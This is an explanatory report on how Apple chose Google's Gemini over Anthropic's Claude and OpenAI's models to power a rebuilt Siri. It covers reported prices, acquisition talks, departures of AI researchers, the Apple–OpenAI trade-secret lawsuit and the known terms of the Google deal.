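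In a joint statement in January 2026, Apple and Google confirmed that Apple had evaluated Google's technology and chosen it, which supports the broad outline of Bloomberg's account. They did not mention Anthropic, OpenAI or any test, and they described Google's technology as the "most capable foundation", which is hard to reconcile with the report that Claude was better. Gurman had also wrongly expected in his column that neither company would ever discuss the partnership publicly, but they announced it about ten weeks later.

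### How little is known about the tests

Nobody has published the tasks Apple used. The only clue is the phrase "basic requests", which is Apple World Today's paraphrase of Bloomberg. It could mean setting a timer, answering a factual question or carrying out an action in an app, and different models might be best at each. It is also unknown whether Apple counted speed or how much computing each request needed as part of quality. Both would be important for an assistant that answers aloud on a very large number of phones.

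No scores have appeared. The reports put Claude first, but they don't say how far ahead of Gemini it was, how ChatGPT compared with Gemini, or how far behind Apple's own models were. Apple may have given up very little by choosing Google if Claude's lead was small, but a large lead would mean that the financial terms counted for a lot.

The reports also omit the model versions, which could change what the result means. AI companies release new models every few months, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, in the middle of the comparison. Claude's lead, first reported in June, may have been over a standard Gemini model that Google had not yet adapted for Siri. Apple may have later tested the custom model against Claude and found it better, which would reconcile Bloomberg's ranking with the joint statement, but no report describes such a test.

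Bloomberg reported that "Rockwell and other executives" drew the conclusion in June, but not who judged the answers. The executives may have relied on results from engineers, paid reviewers or an automatic scoring system. It is also unknown whether the people comparing answers could see which company's model had written them.

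## Why did Apple not sign with Anthropic, its reported favorite?

According to Bloomberg, Anthropic wanted too much money. Bloomberg's reporter, Mark Gurman, described Anthropic's price in three different ways over seven months, and neither company has confirmed any of them. A dispute over money is plausible, but the amount is uncertain. Apple also needed another supplier with a good enough model before it could turn Anthropic down.

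### What Anthropic reportedly asked for

- June 30, 2025: Anthropic wanted "a multibillion-dollar annual fee that increases sharply each year", according to a Bloomberg passage quoted by 9to5Mac. The talks were still going on, and Bloomberg called the terms preliminary.
- September 3, 2025: Anthropic had demanded "more than $1.5 billion a year", according to the Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives republished.
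- Late January 2026: Anthropic had wanted several billion dollars a year, at a price that doubled annually for "the next three years or so". Gurman said this on a technology podcast, in TBPN's *Full Interview* (2026).

According to all three accounts, Anthropic asked for more than Apple wanted to pay. The June and January accounts also report that the fee would have risen steeply, but the September article does not mention an increase.

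The $1.5 billion figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others. If Anthropic wanted a fixed $1.5 billion a year, its fee was neither "multibillion-dollar" nor rising, and the other two accounts are wrong. CNET seems to have understood it as a fixed price. Its article, reprinted as APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*, says Anthropic "would have cost $1.5 billion per year". But Bloomberg wrote "more than", so $1.5 billion may have been a minimum or the payment for the first year. A fee that started at $1.5 billion and doubled annually would average $3.5 billion over three years, which someone could fairly call several billion a year. Anthropic may also have lowered its price during the summer, although no report mentions a revised offer.

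The claim that the fee doubled comes only from the January interview, and there is some reason to doubt it. According to an automated summary, TBPN Digest's *Mark Gurman on Apple's secret Gemini deal, Siri's brand damage* (2025), Gurman described similar terms for OpenAI in November 2025. OpenAI reportedly wanted at least $1 billion in the first year, doubling annually for three years, plus an investment stake. Both companies may have wanted a doubling fee, or Gurman or the summary may have mixed them up. The June report supports a steep increase in Anthropic's fee, but not a specific rate.

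### What the fee would have cost

A fee that starts at *F* and doubles every year totals *F* × (2ⁿ − 1) over *n* years, or seven times the first payment over three years. The table compares four possibilities, in billions of dollars.

| Assumed fee | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's reported $1 billion, unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| $1.5 billion, unchanged | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
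| $1.5 billion, doubling | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 10.5 |
| $3 billion, doubling | 3 | 6 | 12 | 21 |

These inputs come from different reports, and no source combines them into a single offer. The $1.5 billion is from September 2025, Google's price is from November, and the doubling is from January 2026. The $3 billion is only one reading of "several billion". Gurman's wording could also mean three doublings, in which case four payments starting at $1.5 billion would total $22.5 billion.

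The rate of increase matters more than the starting price. At a fixed $1.5 billion a year, Anthropic would have cost Apple $1.5 billion more than Google over three years, a small sum for a company that Gurman expected to report $135 billion to $140 billion in revenue for a single quarter. If Anthropic's price had doubled every year, the difference would have been $7.5 billion, and Apple would have paid six times Google's price in the third year.

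A rising fee would also have fitted badly with Apple's plans. Apple hoped to use an outside model only until its own were powerful enough, according to a Bloomberg passage quoted by Gruber. The fee would therefore have been highest in the later years, when Apple hoped to be relying on its own models. If those models were late, Apple would have had to keep paying or rebuild Siri around another supplier's model.

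Fortune (2026) reports about 1.5 billion iPhone users, so $1.5 billion a year comes to about $1 per user, and $6 billion to about $4. The cost per Siri user would be higher because only newer iPhones can run the rebuilt version. Apple also doesn't charge for Siri, so it would have had no subscription income to cover the increases.

Commentators disagreed about whether Apple should have paid for Claude. Reece wrote in August 2025 that this was "not the time to be cheap" and that Apple needed the best model, whatever it cost. Gruber thought Claude and Gemini were close in quality and both far ahead of Siri. He compared Apple to a buyer who slightly prefers a Mercedes but gets a much better deal on a BMW. Which view is right depends on how much better Claude was than Gemini for Siri. Gruber based his judgment on his own use of the companies' apps, not on Apple's tests.

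### Why Anthropic might have set a high price

Anthropic has made no known public statement about its terms. It declined to comment in June 2025 and did not respond to CNET that November. Its reasons can therefore only be inferred, mostly from what is known about its business.

Apple's contract would have been a large part of that business. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Yu, 2026, *Claude's growth surges, but US$895 billion compute burden clouds Anthropic IPO*). At that rate, $1.5 billion a year would have been more than a quarter of its revenue. Google's revenue in the same quarter was over $100 billion, so $1 billion a year from Apple was about 0.25% of its revenue. Google could also accept a low price for other reasons. Gruber suggested it may have wanted to keep OpenAI and Anthropic away from Apple. Anthropic had more reason to insist that the contract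 itself be profitable.

Rapid growth may explain why Anthropic wanted annual increases. Yu reports that its revenue reached about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twelve times the figure a year earlier. Even if Apple's fee had doubled to $3 billion by then, it would have been only about 4 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue. Anthropic could not have known in mid-2025 exactly how fast it would grow, but a company that expects its other customers to spend much more each year has little reason to give one customer a fixed price.

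Anthropic has also been short of computing power, although the clearest evidence is from a year after the talks:

- Computing cost it 58 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.
- Anthropic buys expensive short-term computing when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. Its amended share-offering filing puts this at $5 billion for one quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*.
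- In a November 2026 survey, 62 percent of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. Nick Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, gives the figures for ChatGPT and Gemini as 37 and 32 percent.

A company short of computing capacity could reasonably charge more for a commitment that takes capacity from its other customers. However, Apple planned to run the model on its own servers, so answering Siri's users would not have used Anthropic's computers. Anthropic would have needed computing power and engineers mainly to train, adapt and update Apple's version. The shortage would have mattered much more if Apple had asked Anthropic to host the model, but no report says it did.

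The contract also offered Anthropic little besides money. Unlike the ChatGPT option, a model that powered Siri invisibly would not bring in subscribers. Apple could also replace it later without telling anyone, as Gruber pointed out about the Google deal.

### Apple's own use of Claude

Apple employees use Claude widely in their work, according to Gurman. In the January interview he said that "Apple runs on Anthropic at this point", referring to product development and many internal tools. He added that Apple had custom versions of Claude on its own servers.

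Macworld described one of these tools, Enchanté, that month. Apple gave its employees the chatbot in November 2025 to help them develop ideas, proofread and get answers to general questions, according to MacRumors' *Apple Employees Using 'Enchanté' Internal AI Chatbot to Speed Up Work* (2026). It offers Claude, Gemini and Apple's own models, but reportedly not OpenAI's. According to heise's *Enchanté*, every department uses it, and it shows the answers from Apple's models beside those from Claude and Gemini so that Apple can check how well its own models do.

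These reports suggest that Apple considers Claude good enough to pay for and trusts it with internal work, but they don't show that Apple thought it was the best model for Siri. Cult of Mac's *Apple almost rebuilt Siri around Claude* attributes Apple's choice of Claude to its strength in coding and multi-step tasks. Some of that strength might carry over to Siri's planner, which also has to work through several steps, but programming is very different from answering short spoken requests. Apple's employees can also use Gemini in Enchanté, so the tool is not evidence that Apple rejected Google's model on quality.

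Apple could also reasonably pay more for an employee's AI use than for a Siri user's. According to *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs* (Kobie, 2026), Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Apple had cut some engineers' AI budgets from $300 to $200 and planned a limit of $100 a day. An engineer who reached that limit would spend as much in one day as 100 iPhone users would cost in a year at $1 each. A better model may easily be worth that if it saves the engineer an hour. Apple also reportedly told some teams to use cheaper or locally hosted models. These measures are consistent with Apple watching what it pays for AI, but they came more than a year after the Siri talks, and Apple did not comment.

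Another possible explanation is that Anthropic refused to let Apple run Claude on Apple's own machines. But if Gurman is right about the custom versions, Anthropic was willing to allow this at least for internal use. Private Cloud Compute would still have been a harder request, because it has stricter conditions and far more users.

iPhone users may still get the option to use Claude. Code in test versions of iOS 27 would let people replace Siri AI with Claude or ChatGPT, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026). Apple sometimes removes features before release, and an optional assistant would differ from the arrangement Apple and Anthropic discussed in 2025.

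### Did price alone end the talks?

In June 2025, Gurman reported that the project was at an early stage and that Apple had not made a final decision. His statement that Apple "was going to rebuild Siri around Claude," which makes the plan sound settled, came only after Apple had chosen Google.

Price alone also doesn't fully explain the decision, because Apple was still considering Claude for Siri's planner in September, though the two companies had already disagreed about money in June. Apple was testing Google's model at the time. No report says when the talks with Anthropic ended or which company ended them. Apple seems to have looked for alternatives because of Anthropic's price, and Google then offered one that was cheaper and good enough. MacRumors wrote that Apple chose Google "at least in part" because of money.

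Gurman also wrote, in a November 2025 column quoted by Daring Fireball, that Google made more financial sense partly because of its existing search relationship with Apple. In January he said that Google had been "an afterthought" while its antitrust case was under way. If so, Anthropic faced less competition in the early talks and could ask for more. But Google's return began before the September 2025 ruling in that case.

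Other writers have suggested reasons that have nothing to do with price, but each has a weakness:

- Search: MacStories argued that Anthropic could not power a Siri that answers questions from the web, because it has no search index of its own and relies on Brave Search. Gurman later said that Apple had built the search feature itself and that the new Siri used Google's model but none of its services. Apple could presumably have combined its own search system with Claude too.
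- Data protection: An analyst quoted by Fortune, Mudassir, suggested that Google could offer stronger guarantees on privacy and intellectual property because it owns its cloud. This would matter little if the model ran on Apple's servers, as Apple had planned when it was negotiating with Anthropic. It would matter more if Apple already expected to use Google's data centers when it signed.
- A better Gemini: Cult of Mac credits Gemini 3, released in November 2025, with putting Google back in contention. It may have made Apple more confident about signing, but Apple had been testing a Google model since September.

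Apple's only public explanation is that Google offered the "most capable foundation". This is weak evidence against a dispute over price, because a company announcing a new supplier is unlikely to say that it had preferred another one but found it too expensive. Apple and Google did not disclose the terms of their deal, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026).

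Every figure for Anthropic's price comes from Gurman and his unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether any of them spoke for Anthropic. People at Apple would have had a motive to talk in June, because a report that Apple might turn to OpenAI could have pushed Anthropic to lower its price. Gurman's later remark that Anthropic was "holding them over a barrel" also describes the talks as Apple would have seen them. Gurman did not report what Apple offered to pay, so it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic asked for an unusually high price or Apple made an unusually low offer.

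## Did Apple reject OpenAI, or did OpenAI decline?

Apple says it evaluated Google's technology and found it the best foundation for its models. People close to OpenAI say the company chose not to supply Apple with a model. Both accounts can be true, because Apple has never said that it turned OpenAI down, and nobody speaking for OpenAI is known to have said that Apple offered it the contract.

OpenAI's side of the story first appeared in the Financial Times in January 2026, in the same week as the Google announcement. 9to5Mac's *Apple will pay billions for Gemini; OpenAI decided against Siri deal* quotes the passage. According to a person close to OpenAI, the company made "a conscious decision" in the fall of 2025 not to be Apple's "custom model provider" and to focus instead on building an AI device to leapfrog the big technology companies. OpenAI declined to comment.

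9to5Mac pointed out that OpenAI may have refused an actual proposal, or may only have decided to say no if Apple made one. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* shortens the claim to a decision "not to provide models to Apple", leaving out the word "custom". The omission matters because OpenAI went on providing ChatGPT as an option in Siri.

Four months later, Bloomberg's *Apple-OpenAI Alliance Frays, Setting Up Possible Legal Fight* (2026) gave a different reason. Its unnamed sources said OpenAI was not interested in working on Apple's new models because it "felt burned by the initial relationship", meaning the ChatGPT deal. "Apple has so much market power that they can dictate terms," an OpenAI executive said. The article adds that Apple had weighed "a broader arrangement with OpenAI" before signing with Google. This suggests Apple took OpenAI seriously as a supplier, though it could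 have weighed an arrangement without offering one.

OpenAI could have had both reasons, but its side gave them only after Apple had announced another supplier. John Gruber wrote in Daring Fireball's *Gurman Reports that OpenAI Is Unhappy With Apple Deal* (2026) that the refusal would be easier to believe if OpenAI had mentioned it before the announcement, "not months later". This is slightly unfair, because the Financial Times had published its version within days. Still, both companies have a motive to prefer their own account, since OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public and would rather say it declined the contract than lost it, while Apple would rather say it chose the best model than the best one still available.

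### OpenAI's disappointment with the ChatGPT deal

OpenAI initially believed that putting ChatGPT in Siri could bring in billions of dollars a year in subscriptions, according to Bloomberg. ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month in 2024. At that price, making $2 billion a year before Apple took its share would have required about 8.3 million people to pay for a full year. That is well under 1 percent of iPhone users, so the hope was not absurd. But only newer iPhones could run Apple Intelligence, and OpenAI would gain only from people who would not have subscribed without the Siri integration.

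Bloomberg's sources said the revenue had not come close to that level. A source told The Information that the partnership had brought OpenAI almost no additional traffic, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI blames the way Apple built the feature. Users often have to say or type "ChatGPT" to get an answer from it, and the answer appears in a small window with limited information. OpenAI executives also think that Apple did too little to promote the feature and that the result has hurt ChatGPT's reputation.

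OpenAI's own user studies reportedly found that Apple's customers overwhelmingly prefer the separate ChatGPT app. Poor integration would explain this, but so would the app's popularity. Daring Fireball notes that it had been first in Apple's App Store for most of the previous two years. People who already had it on their phones had little reason to go through Siri.

The deal also cost OpenAI money. Apple paid no fee, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that OpenAI had to pay Microsoft to host ChatGPT. Each question from a user who never subscribed was therefore an expense for OpenAI.

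These complaints only partly explain why OpenAI would refuse to supply a custom model. Apple would have paid for that model directly, whether or not anyone subscribed to ChatGPT, and run it on its own servers, so the new contract could have avoided the main financial problems of the old one. But it would not have solved the problem of trust, because OpenAI would have had to assign engineers to a model for a single customer that it believed had already let it down.

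Some of the complaints also came too late to have influenced a decision in the fall of 2025, when ChatGPT had been available in Siri for less than a year. OpenAI tried to rework the deal in the "recent months" before May 2026, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI considers legal action against Apple in strained relationship* (2026).

### OpenAI's plan to build its own devices

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying io, a hardware startup co-founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* puts the price at $6.4 billion, and Apple later put it at about $6.5 billion. Another co-founder, Tang Tan, who had led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, became OpenAI's chief hardware officer.

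OpenAI wanted to control its own products rather than rely on companies such as Apple, according to Herrera (2026) in *Apple accuses OpenAI, and former design star Jony Ive’s io Products firm*. Sam Altman, its chief executive, envisions AI devices replacing smartphones as the main consumer gadget. Supplying a model to improve Siri would have made the iPhone harder to replace.

Its first device is reportedly less ambitious. Bloomberg has described a doughnut-shaped smart speaker costing more than $300, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). But it would compete quite directly with Siri, because people would use it by talking to an assistant.

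The timing fits this motive better than it fits the complaints about ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed in November 2025 that it had finished its first prototypes, so it was working on them at about the time it reportedly decided against the Apple contract.

Apple had its own reasons to be wary of OpenAI. Its executives had been angry since at least the spring of 2025 that OpenAI was recruiting Apple's hardware engineers, according to Bloomberg. OpenAI was offering the engineers stock packages worth millions of dollars more than Apple's. The Decoder suggested that Apple may also have seen Ive's device as a threat while worrying little about Google's Pixel phones.

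Apple still considered OpenAI at first despite this rivalry. At the end of June 2025, more than a month after OpenAI announced the io purchase, Bloomberg reported that Apple had asked OpenAI for a version of its model to test. Apple later signed with Google, even though Google makes Android.

Apple reportedly also worried about privacy. It doubted ChatGPT's privacy standards even in 2024, but according to Bloomberg's sources, it felt it had no choice because its own features were far from ready. This concern should have mattered less for a custom model on Apple's servers, since OpenAI would not have received users' requests.

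### Can both accounts be true?

The two accounts would contradict each other if Apple had offered OpenAI the contract and turned to Google only after OpenAI refused, or if OpenAI had kept competing until Apple rejected it. No published report describes either sequence.

Reports from 2025 suggest that OpenAI stopped being a candidate while Apple was still comparing models. It was reportedly behind Anthropic in June, and Bloomberg's September 3 list of possible suppliers for Siri's planner did not include it. By early November, Mark Gurman was describing a choice between Anthropic and Google.

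OpenAI was therefore no longer among the reported contenders before fall formally began. Bloomberg's list may have been incomplete, and the Financial Times's source may have used "autumn" loosely. But Apple may already have lost interest by the time OpenAI made its decision.

If OpenAI withdrew around the start of September, it left Apple with two outside suppliers to choose from. Apple could then truthfully call Google's technology the most capable foundation available to it, even if it had preferred OpenAI's. If OpenAI decided in November, when Apple and Google were finalizing their agreement, it was turning down a job that Apple was about to give to Google.

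The two companies may also have described the same negotiation differently. OpenAI reportedly asked for a fee that doubled every year plus an investment stake, though the evidence for this is thin. If OpenAI did not much want the contract and asked for a very high price instead of refusing outright, Apple could say it had rejected the offer as too expensive while OpenAI said it had not wanted the deal.

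The claim that OpenAI declined is plausible, but a refusal probably did not decide the outcome, because Google still had to beat Anthropic and reportedly did so on price. There is even less evidence that Apple rejected OpenAI. Commentators inferred a rejection from the result. Fortune, for example, called the Google deal "bad news for OpenAI" the day after the announcement.

### The legal disputes of 2026

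By May 2026, OpenAI was working with an outside law firm on possible action over the ChatGPT deal. According to Bloomberg, one option was to send Apple a notice alleging breach of contract without suing, but OpenAI still hoped to settle out of court. The New York Times confirmed the preparations with its own source and suggested that the threat could be a bargaining chip.

Gruber noted that Bloomberg's story did not name any contract term that Apple had broken. OpenAI may have expected Apple to feature ChatGPT more prominently, but the contract may not have required it. OpenAI is not known to have sent the notice.

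Apple sued first, on July 10, 2026, naming as defendants OpenAI, io, Tan and Chang Liu, an engineer who had left Apple for OpenAI in January. The case concerns hardware secrets, not the choice of a model for Siri. In its complaint, Apple (2026) accuses Liu of downloading dozens of confidential files after he left. It also alleges that Tan told job applicants who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews. Apple states in a footnote that the ChatGPT agreement "is not at issue here".

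OpenAI denies the accusations. Its *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) includes messages in which Liu's former colleagues at Apple asked him for help with their work after he had left. OpenAI also said it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets, and on August 5 it asked the court to dismiss the case. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said at least some of what Apple alleges may be legal, according to the San Francisco Examiner's *OpenAI preps for what could be another bitter battle* (2026).

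Apple had meanwhile asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop OpenAI from using the disputed information while the case continues. Judge Edward Davila heard the arguments on October 14. He said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, according to Claims Journal, but called Apple's request to inspect every device and file store containing its secrets a "huge ask".

OpenAI voluntarily agreed that day not to use the alleged secrets during the case, according to Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*. It also agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*.

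Hours before the hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It said an employee who had left Apple for OpenAI and then returned had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and possibly bring its own claims. Apple said it had found no evidence to support the accusation.

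By October 28, the court had ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). By then, no ruling had been reported on the injunction or OpenAI's request to dismiss the case.

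## Did Apple consider buying an AI company or waiting for its own model?

Apple reportedly considered both. In the summer of 2025, its executives discussed buying Perplexity or Mistral, though nobody has reported an offer. Apple also kept developing its own large model, which it hoped would eventually replace Gemini. Neither option was likely to provide a better model in time for the new version of Siri, which Apple planned to release in the spring of 2026.

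### The talks about Perplexity

Perplexity runs an AI search engine, which looks up a user's question on the web and writes an answer from what it finds. Gurman (2025) reported in *Apple executives have held internal talks about buying AI startup Perplexity* that Adrian Perica, Apple's head of corporate deals, discussed a possible bid with Eddy Cue and Apple's top AI decision-makers in June 2025. The talks were at an early stage, and Apple had not raised a bid with Perplexity's management. Perplexity said it knew of no acquisition talks.

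Investors had recently valued Perplexity at $14 billion, while Apple's largest acquisition was still its $3 billion purchase of the headphone maker Beats in 2014. By September, Perplexity's valuation had risen to between $18 billion and $20 billion, and Wedbush Securities analyst Dan Ives thought Apple might have to pay about $30 billion for the company (Smith, 2025, *Frustrated Wall Street analysts want Apple to buy Perplexity*).

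An acquisition would have given Apple AI researchers, a known brand and a product with 22 million active users. It would also have given Apple some protection if the court in Google's antitrust case had banned Google's search payments to Apple. Gurman expected Apple to wait for that ruling before opening any talks. In September the judge let the payments continue, so Apple had less need for a search engine of its own.

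Apple also considered a partnership that would make Perplexity a search option in Safari and Siri. The companies had met several times, and Apple's AI team was evaluating Perplexity's technology. One obstacle was that Perplexity was close to a similar deal with Samsung, Apple's biggest smartphone competitor.

Buying Perplexity could have helped Siri answer questions from the web, but the features Apple had postponed also needed a model that could plan several steps and understand private messages. Perplexity relied on models from OpenAI and other developers, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple still debating Mistral and Perplexity M&A amid looming Google Search shakeup*. Apple could therefore have spent $14 billion or more and still needed a model supplier.

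Apple was also building its own alternative to Perplexity. Smith cites a Bloomberg report that a feature called World Knowledge Answers would let Siri summarize information from the web by early 2026.

### Mistral and other companies

Mistral, a French startup founded in 2023, develops its own models, so it was closer to what Apple needed for Siri. The Information reported in August 2025 that Apple had discussed buying it, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*Apple internally discussed buying Mistral, Perplexity, the Information reports*, 2025). Mistral was then trying to raise money at a $10 billion valuation, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Apple internally discussed buying Mistral, Perplexity, the Information reports*.

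Mistral is known for open-weight models, whose parameters others can download. These models are smaller and faster than many competing ones, according to Techzine's *Apple considered acquiring Mistral AI and Perplexity*. Apple could have tested them without buying the company, so it would have paid mainly for Mistral's researchers and any models they built later. It is unclear whether a smaller model could have handled Siri's planning, since Apple reportedly chose a model eight times the size of its own for that task.

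Apple's executives disagreed about large acquisitions. Cue was the strongest supporter, according to 9to5Mac's summary of a report by The Information. He had earlier argued for buying Netflix and Tesla, but Tim Cook rejected both ideas. Craig Federighi, the head of software, was reluctant because he believed his team could catch up on its own. He was also helping to lead the project that tested outside models, which was compatible with his reluctance because Apple could rent a model and still build the rest of Siri itself.

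In July, Cook had said publicly that Apple was "very open" to acquisitions that would speed up its plans, but Apple was telling bankers that it would stick to smaller AI deals.

Earlier in 2025, Apple had also met Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, to discuss a deal for her startup, Thinking Machines Lab. The talks never reached an advanced stage, according to Bloomberg, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple looked at Mira Murati’s AI startup after OpenAI exit*. Investors valued the startup at $10 billion, but it had no product yet, so Apple would have been buying a team that still had to build a model.

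### Apple's trillion-parameter model

Apple's alternative to buying an AI company was to wait for its own researchers to build a model. On November 5, 2025, Bloomberg reported that the researchers were working on a cloud model with one trillion parameters, which Apple hoped to have ready for consumer products "as early as next year". Bloomberg's sources, as quoted by 9to5Mac, said Apple did not want to use Gemini long term and hoped to replace it with an in-house model.

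The claim that Gemini was a "stopgap" comes from a Bloomberg report. *Apple to use Google's AI model to run new Siri* (Reuters, 2025) uses that word in its summary of the report. Apple has not confirmed the claim. When Apple and Google announced their collaboration in January 2026, they called it multi-year and did not describe it as temporary. Apple could still intend to replace Gemini after several years.

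By August, Apple had reportedly begun testing its own model with one trillion parameters, but no results have appeared. The model would have been close to the reported size of Google's, though not necessarily as good.

Nobody has reported whether Apple finished the model, postponed it or dropped it. In June 2026, Apple introduced five models built with Google, including a cloud model that Apple trained on Gemini's outputs, according to Clubic's *Apple a ses propres modèles d’IA, mais Google fournit la puissance* (2026). Apple may have used some of its earlier work in these models.

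According to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, Apple also used the name Apple Foundation Models internally for Google's 1.2-trillion-parameter model. A report of a new Apple Foundation Model therefore does not show that Apple built it alone.

### Researchers who left Apple

While Apple was working on its own model, it was losing AI researchers who could build it. The table lists departures that Bloomberg reported.

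| Researcher | Reported | New employer |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Gunter, a senior deputy on the models team | June 2025 | Meta |
| Ruoming Pang, head of the models team | July 2025 | Meta |
| Mark Lee | July 2025 | Meta |
| Bowen Zhang | July 2025 | Meta |
| John Peebles and Nan Du | September 2025 | OpenAI |
| Zhao Meng | September 2025 | Anthropic |
| Haoxuan You and Bailin Wang | January 2026 | Meta |
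| Yinfei Yang | January 2026 | Own startup |

The details for July come from The Japan Times (2025), those for September from The Hans India's *Apple Faces Major AI Talent Drain as Key Researchers Exit*, and those for January from Bloomberg's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026). The list is incomplete, because about a dozen other top AI researchers had also left by December 2025, according to Gurman's *Apple rocked by executive departures* (2025).

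Pang's departure was probably the most damaging. He had run a team of roughly 100 people, most of whom reported directly to him. Zhifeng Chen took over and added a layer of managers. Zirui Wang, whom Bloomberg had named as one of the possible managers, had also left by the end of January.

Meta offered Pang tens of millions of dollars a year, according to *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree* (Gurman, 2025). The Japan Times later put the package at more than $200 million. Both figures could be right if the larger one covers several years. Meta was offering other engineers $10 million to $40 million a year, while Apple typically paid its AI engineers half the market rate or less, according to Maginative's *Apple Considers Powering Siri with AI from OpenAI or Anthropic*. Apple did make counteroffers to the team behind MLX, its open-source machine learning software,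 after nearly all the team's members threatened to leave.

### Did the departures cause the search?

Apple's search for an outside model began before the departures. Mike Rockwell started evaluating other companies' models as soon as he took over Siri in March 2025, according to Neowin's *Siri may soon rely on OpenAI or Anthropic*. Gunter left about three months later, and news of Pang's departure came a week after Bloomberg reported Apple's talks with Anthropic and OpenAI.

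The search may instead have encouraged people to leave. In his July article on Pang, Gurman wrote that the discussions about outside models had hurt morale on the models team in the preceding weeks. Some members felt that Apple was blaming them for its slow progress in AI, according to 9to5Mac. In December, Gurman reported that Apple's growing use of outside technology such as Gemini particularly worried employees working on language models.

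Pay could explain many of the departures even if Apple's search for an outside model played no part. On the day Bloomberg reported Pang's move, Meta also hired one researcher from OpenAI and another who had worked on Claude at Anthropic. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was considering a competitor's model. The available reports don't show how much pay or the search mattered to any particular researcher.

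The departures made waiting riskier. By November, Apple was relying on a smaller and less experienced team to match companies that had been ahead of it from the start. This may have strengthened the case for a deal with Google, and a deal would have given the remaining researchers another reason to leave.

### What each option would have cost

Apple could afford any of these options. Its revenue was $479 billion in the fiscal year that ended on September 26, 2026 (Apple, 2026). Its free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital spending, was $136 billion, according to a figure quoted in *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026).

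| Option | Cost | What Siri would have gained, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Buy Perplexity | $14 billion valuation in June 2025; an analyst later estimated a price of $30 billion | Web search, but no model of the kind it needed |
| Buy Mistral | $10 billion valuation sought in August 2025 | Smaller models and a team to build larger ones; no date reported |
| Wait for Apple's own model | Not published | A trillion-parameter model, in 2026 at the earliest |
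| Rent Gemini | About $1 billion a year, reportedly | A 1.2-trillion-parameter model, planned for spring 2026 |

At $1 billion a year, Apple could rent Gemini for 14 years for the price of Perplexity at its June valuation. This comparison overstates the case for renting, because Apple would have owned Perplexity and could have earned money from it. But Apple would still have needed to pay for a model. Buying Mistral at $10 billion would have cost as much as ten years of Gemini, and Apple would also have had to pay to train and run larger models.

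The cost of waiting is harder to estimate because Apple doesn't publish its spending on AI. The closest figure is its capital spending, which covers data centers but also offices, shops and manufacturing equipment. This was between $9.4 billion and $12.7 billion a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025, according to data from Apple's filings on edgar.tools. Smith contrasts this "asset-light strategy" with the tens of billions that competitors have invested in computing for AI.

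Apple's capital spending then fell to $6.8 billion in the nine months to June 2026, from $9.5 billion a year earlier, according to its cash-flow statement filed with the SEC, the US securities regulator. Evans's figures imply about $9 billion for the full fiscal year. Apple was therefore not building data centers on the scale of its competitors while it worked on its own large model.

This does not mean that Apple was spending less on AI, because a company that rents computing power usually records the cost as an operating expense. In its quarterly report for June, Apple (2026) reported spending $34.0 billion on research and development over nine months, $8.4 billion (about a third) more than a year earlier. Even nine full months of Google's reported fee would account for less than a tenth of that increase. The report does not separate AI from Apple's other research.

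Keeping the models team together would also have been expensive. If Apple had paid each of the team's roughly 100 members $10 million a year, the low end of Meta's reported offers, it would have spent $1 billion a year, as much as Google's reported fee. Apple would not have needed to pay everyone that much, but salaries were only part of the cost of a competitive model.

Saving time was a stronger reason for Apple to rent a model than saving money. Apple had already missed one deadline for Siri, and its own model might not have been ready or good enough in 2026. Gemini already existed, and Apple had been testing a version of it since September 2025. Renting saved less time than Apple had hoped, because the Gemini-based Siri also missed its spring target.

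## What did Google agree to supply, and on what terms?

Apple and Google have confirmed only the outline of their agreement. In a January 2026 statement on Google's blog, they described a multi-year collaboration in which the next Apple Foundation Models would be based on Gemini models and Google's "cloud technology". They did not disclose the price or the exact length of the agreement. A month later, Sundar Pichai told investors that Google had become Apple's preferred cloud provider, according to 新浪网's *谷歌确认与苹果合作 后者正开发基于Gemini的基础模型* (2026).

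The more specific terms come from news reports that cite unnamed sources. The price and the size of the model first appeared in Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025), two months before the announcement. The companies were still finalizing the agreement then, so the signed version may differ.

| Term | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than one year | Confirmed by both companies |
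| What Google supplies | Gemini models and cloud technology | Confirmed by both companies |
| Size of the model | 1.2 trillion parameters | Reported by Bloomberg |
| Price | About $1 billion a year | Reported by Bloomberg |
| Type of contract | Cloud computing, possibly worth several billion dollars over time | Reported by the Financial Times |
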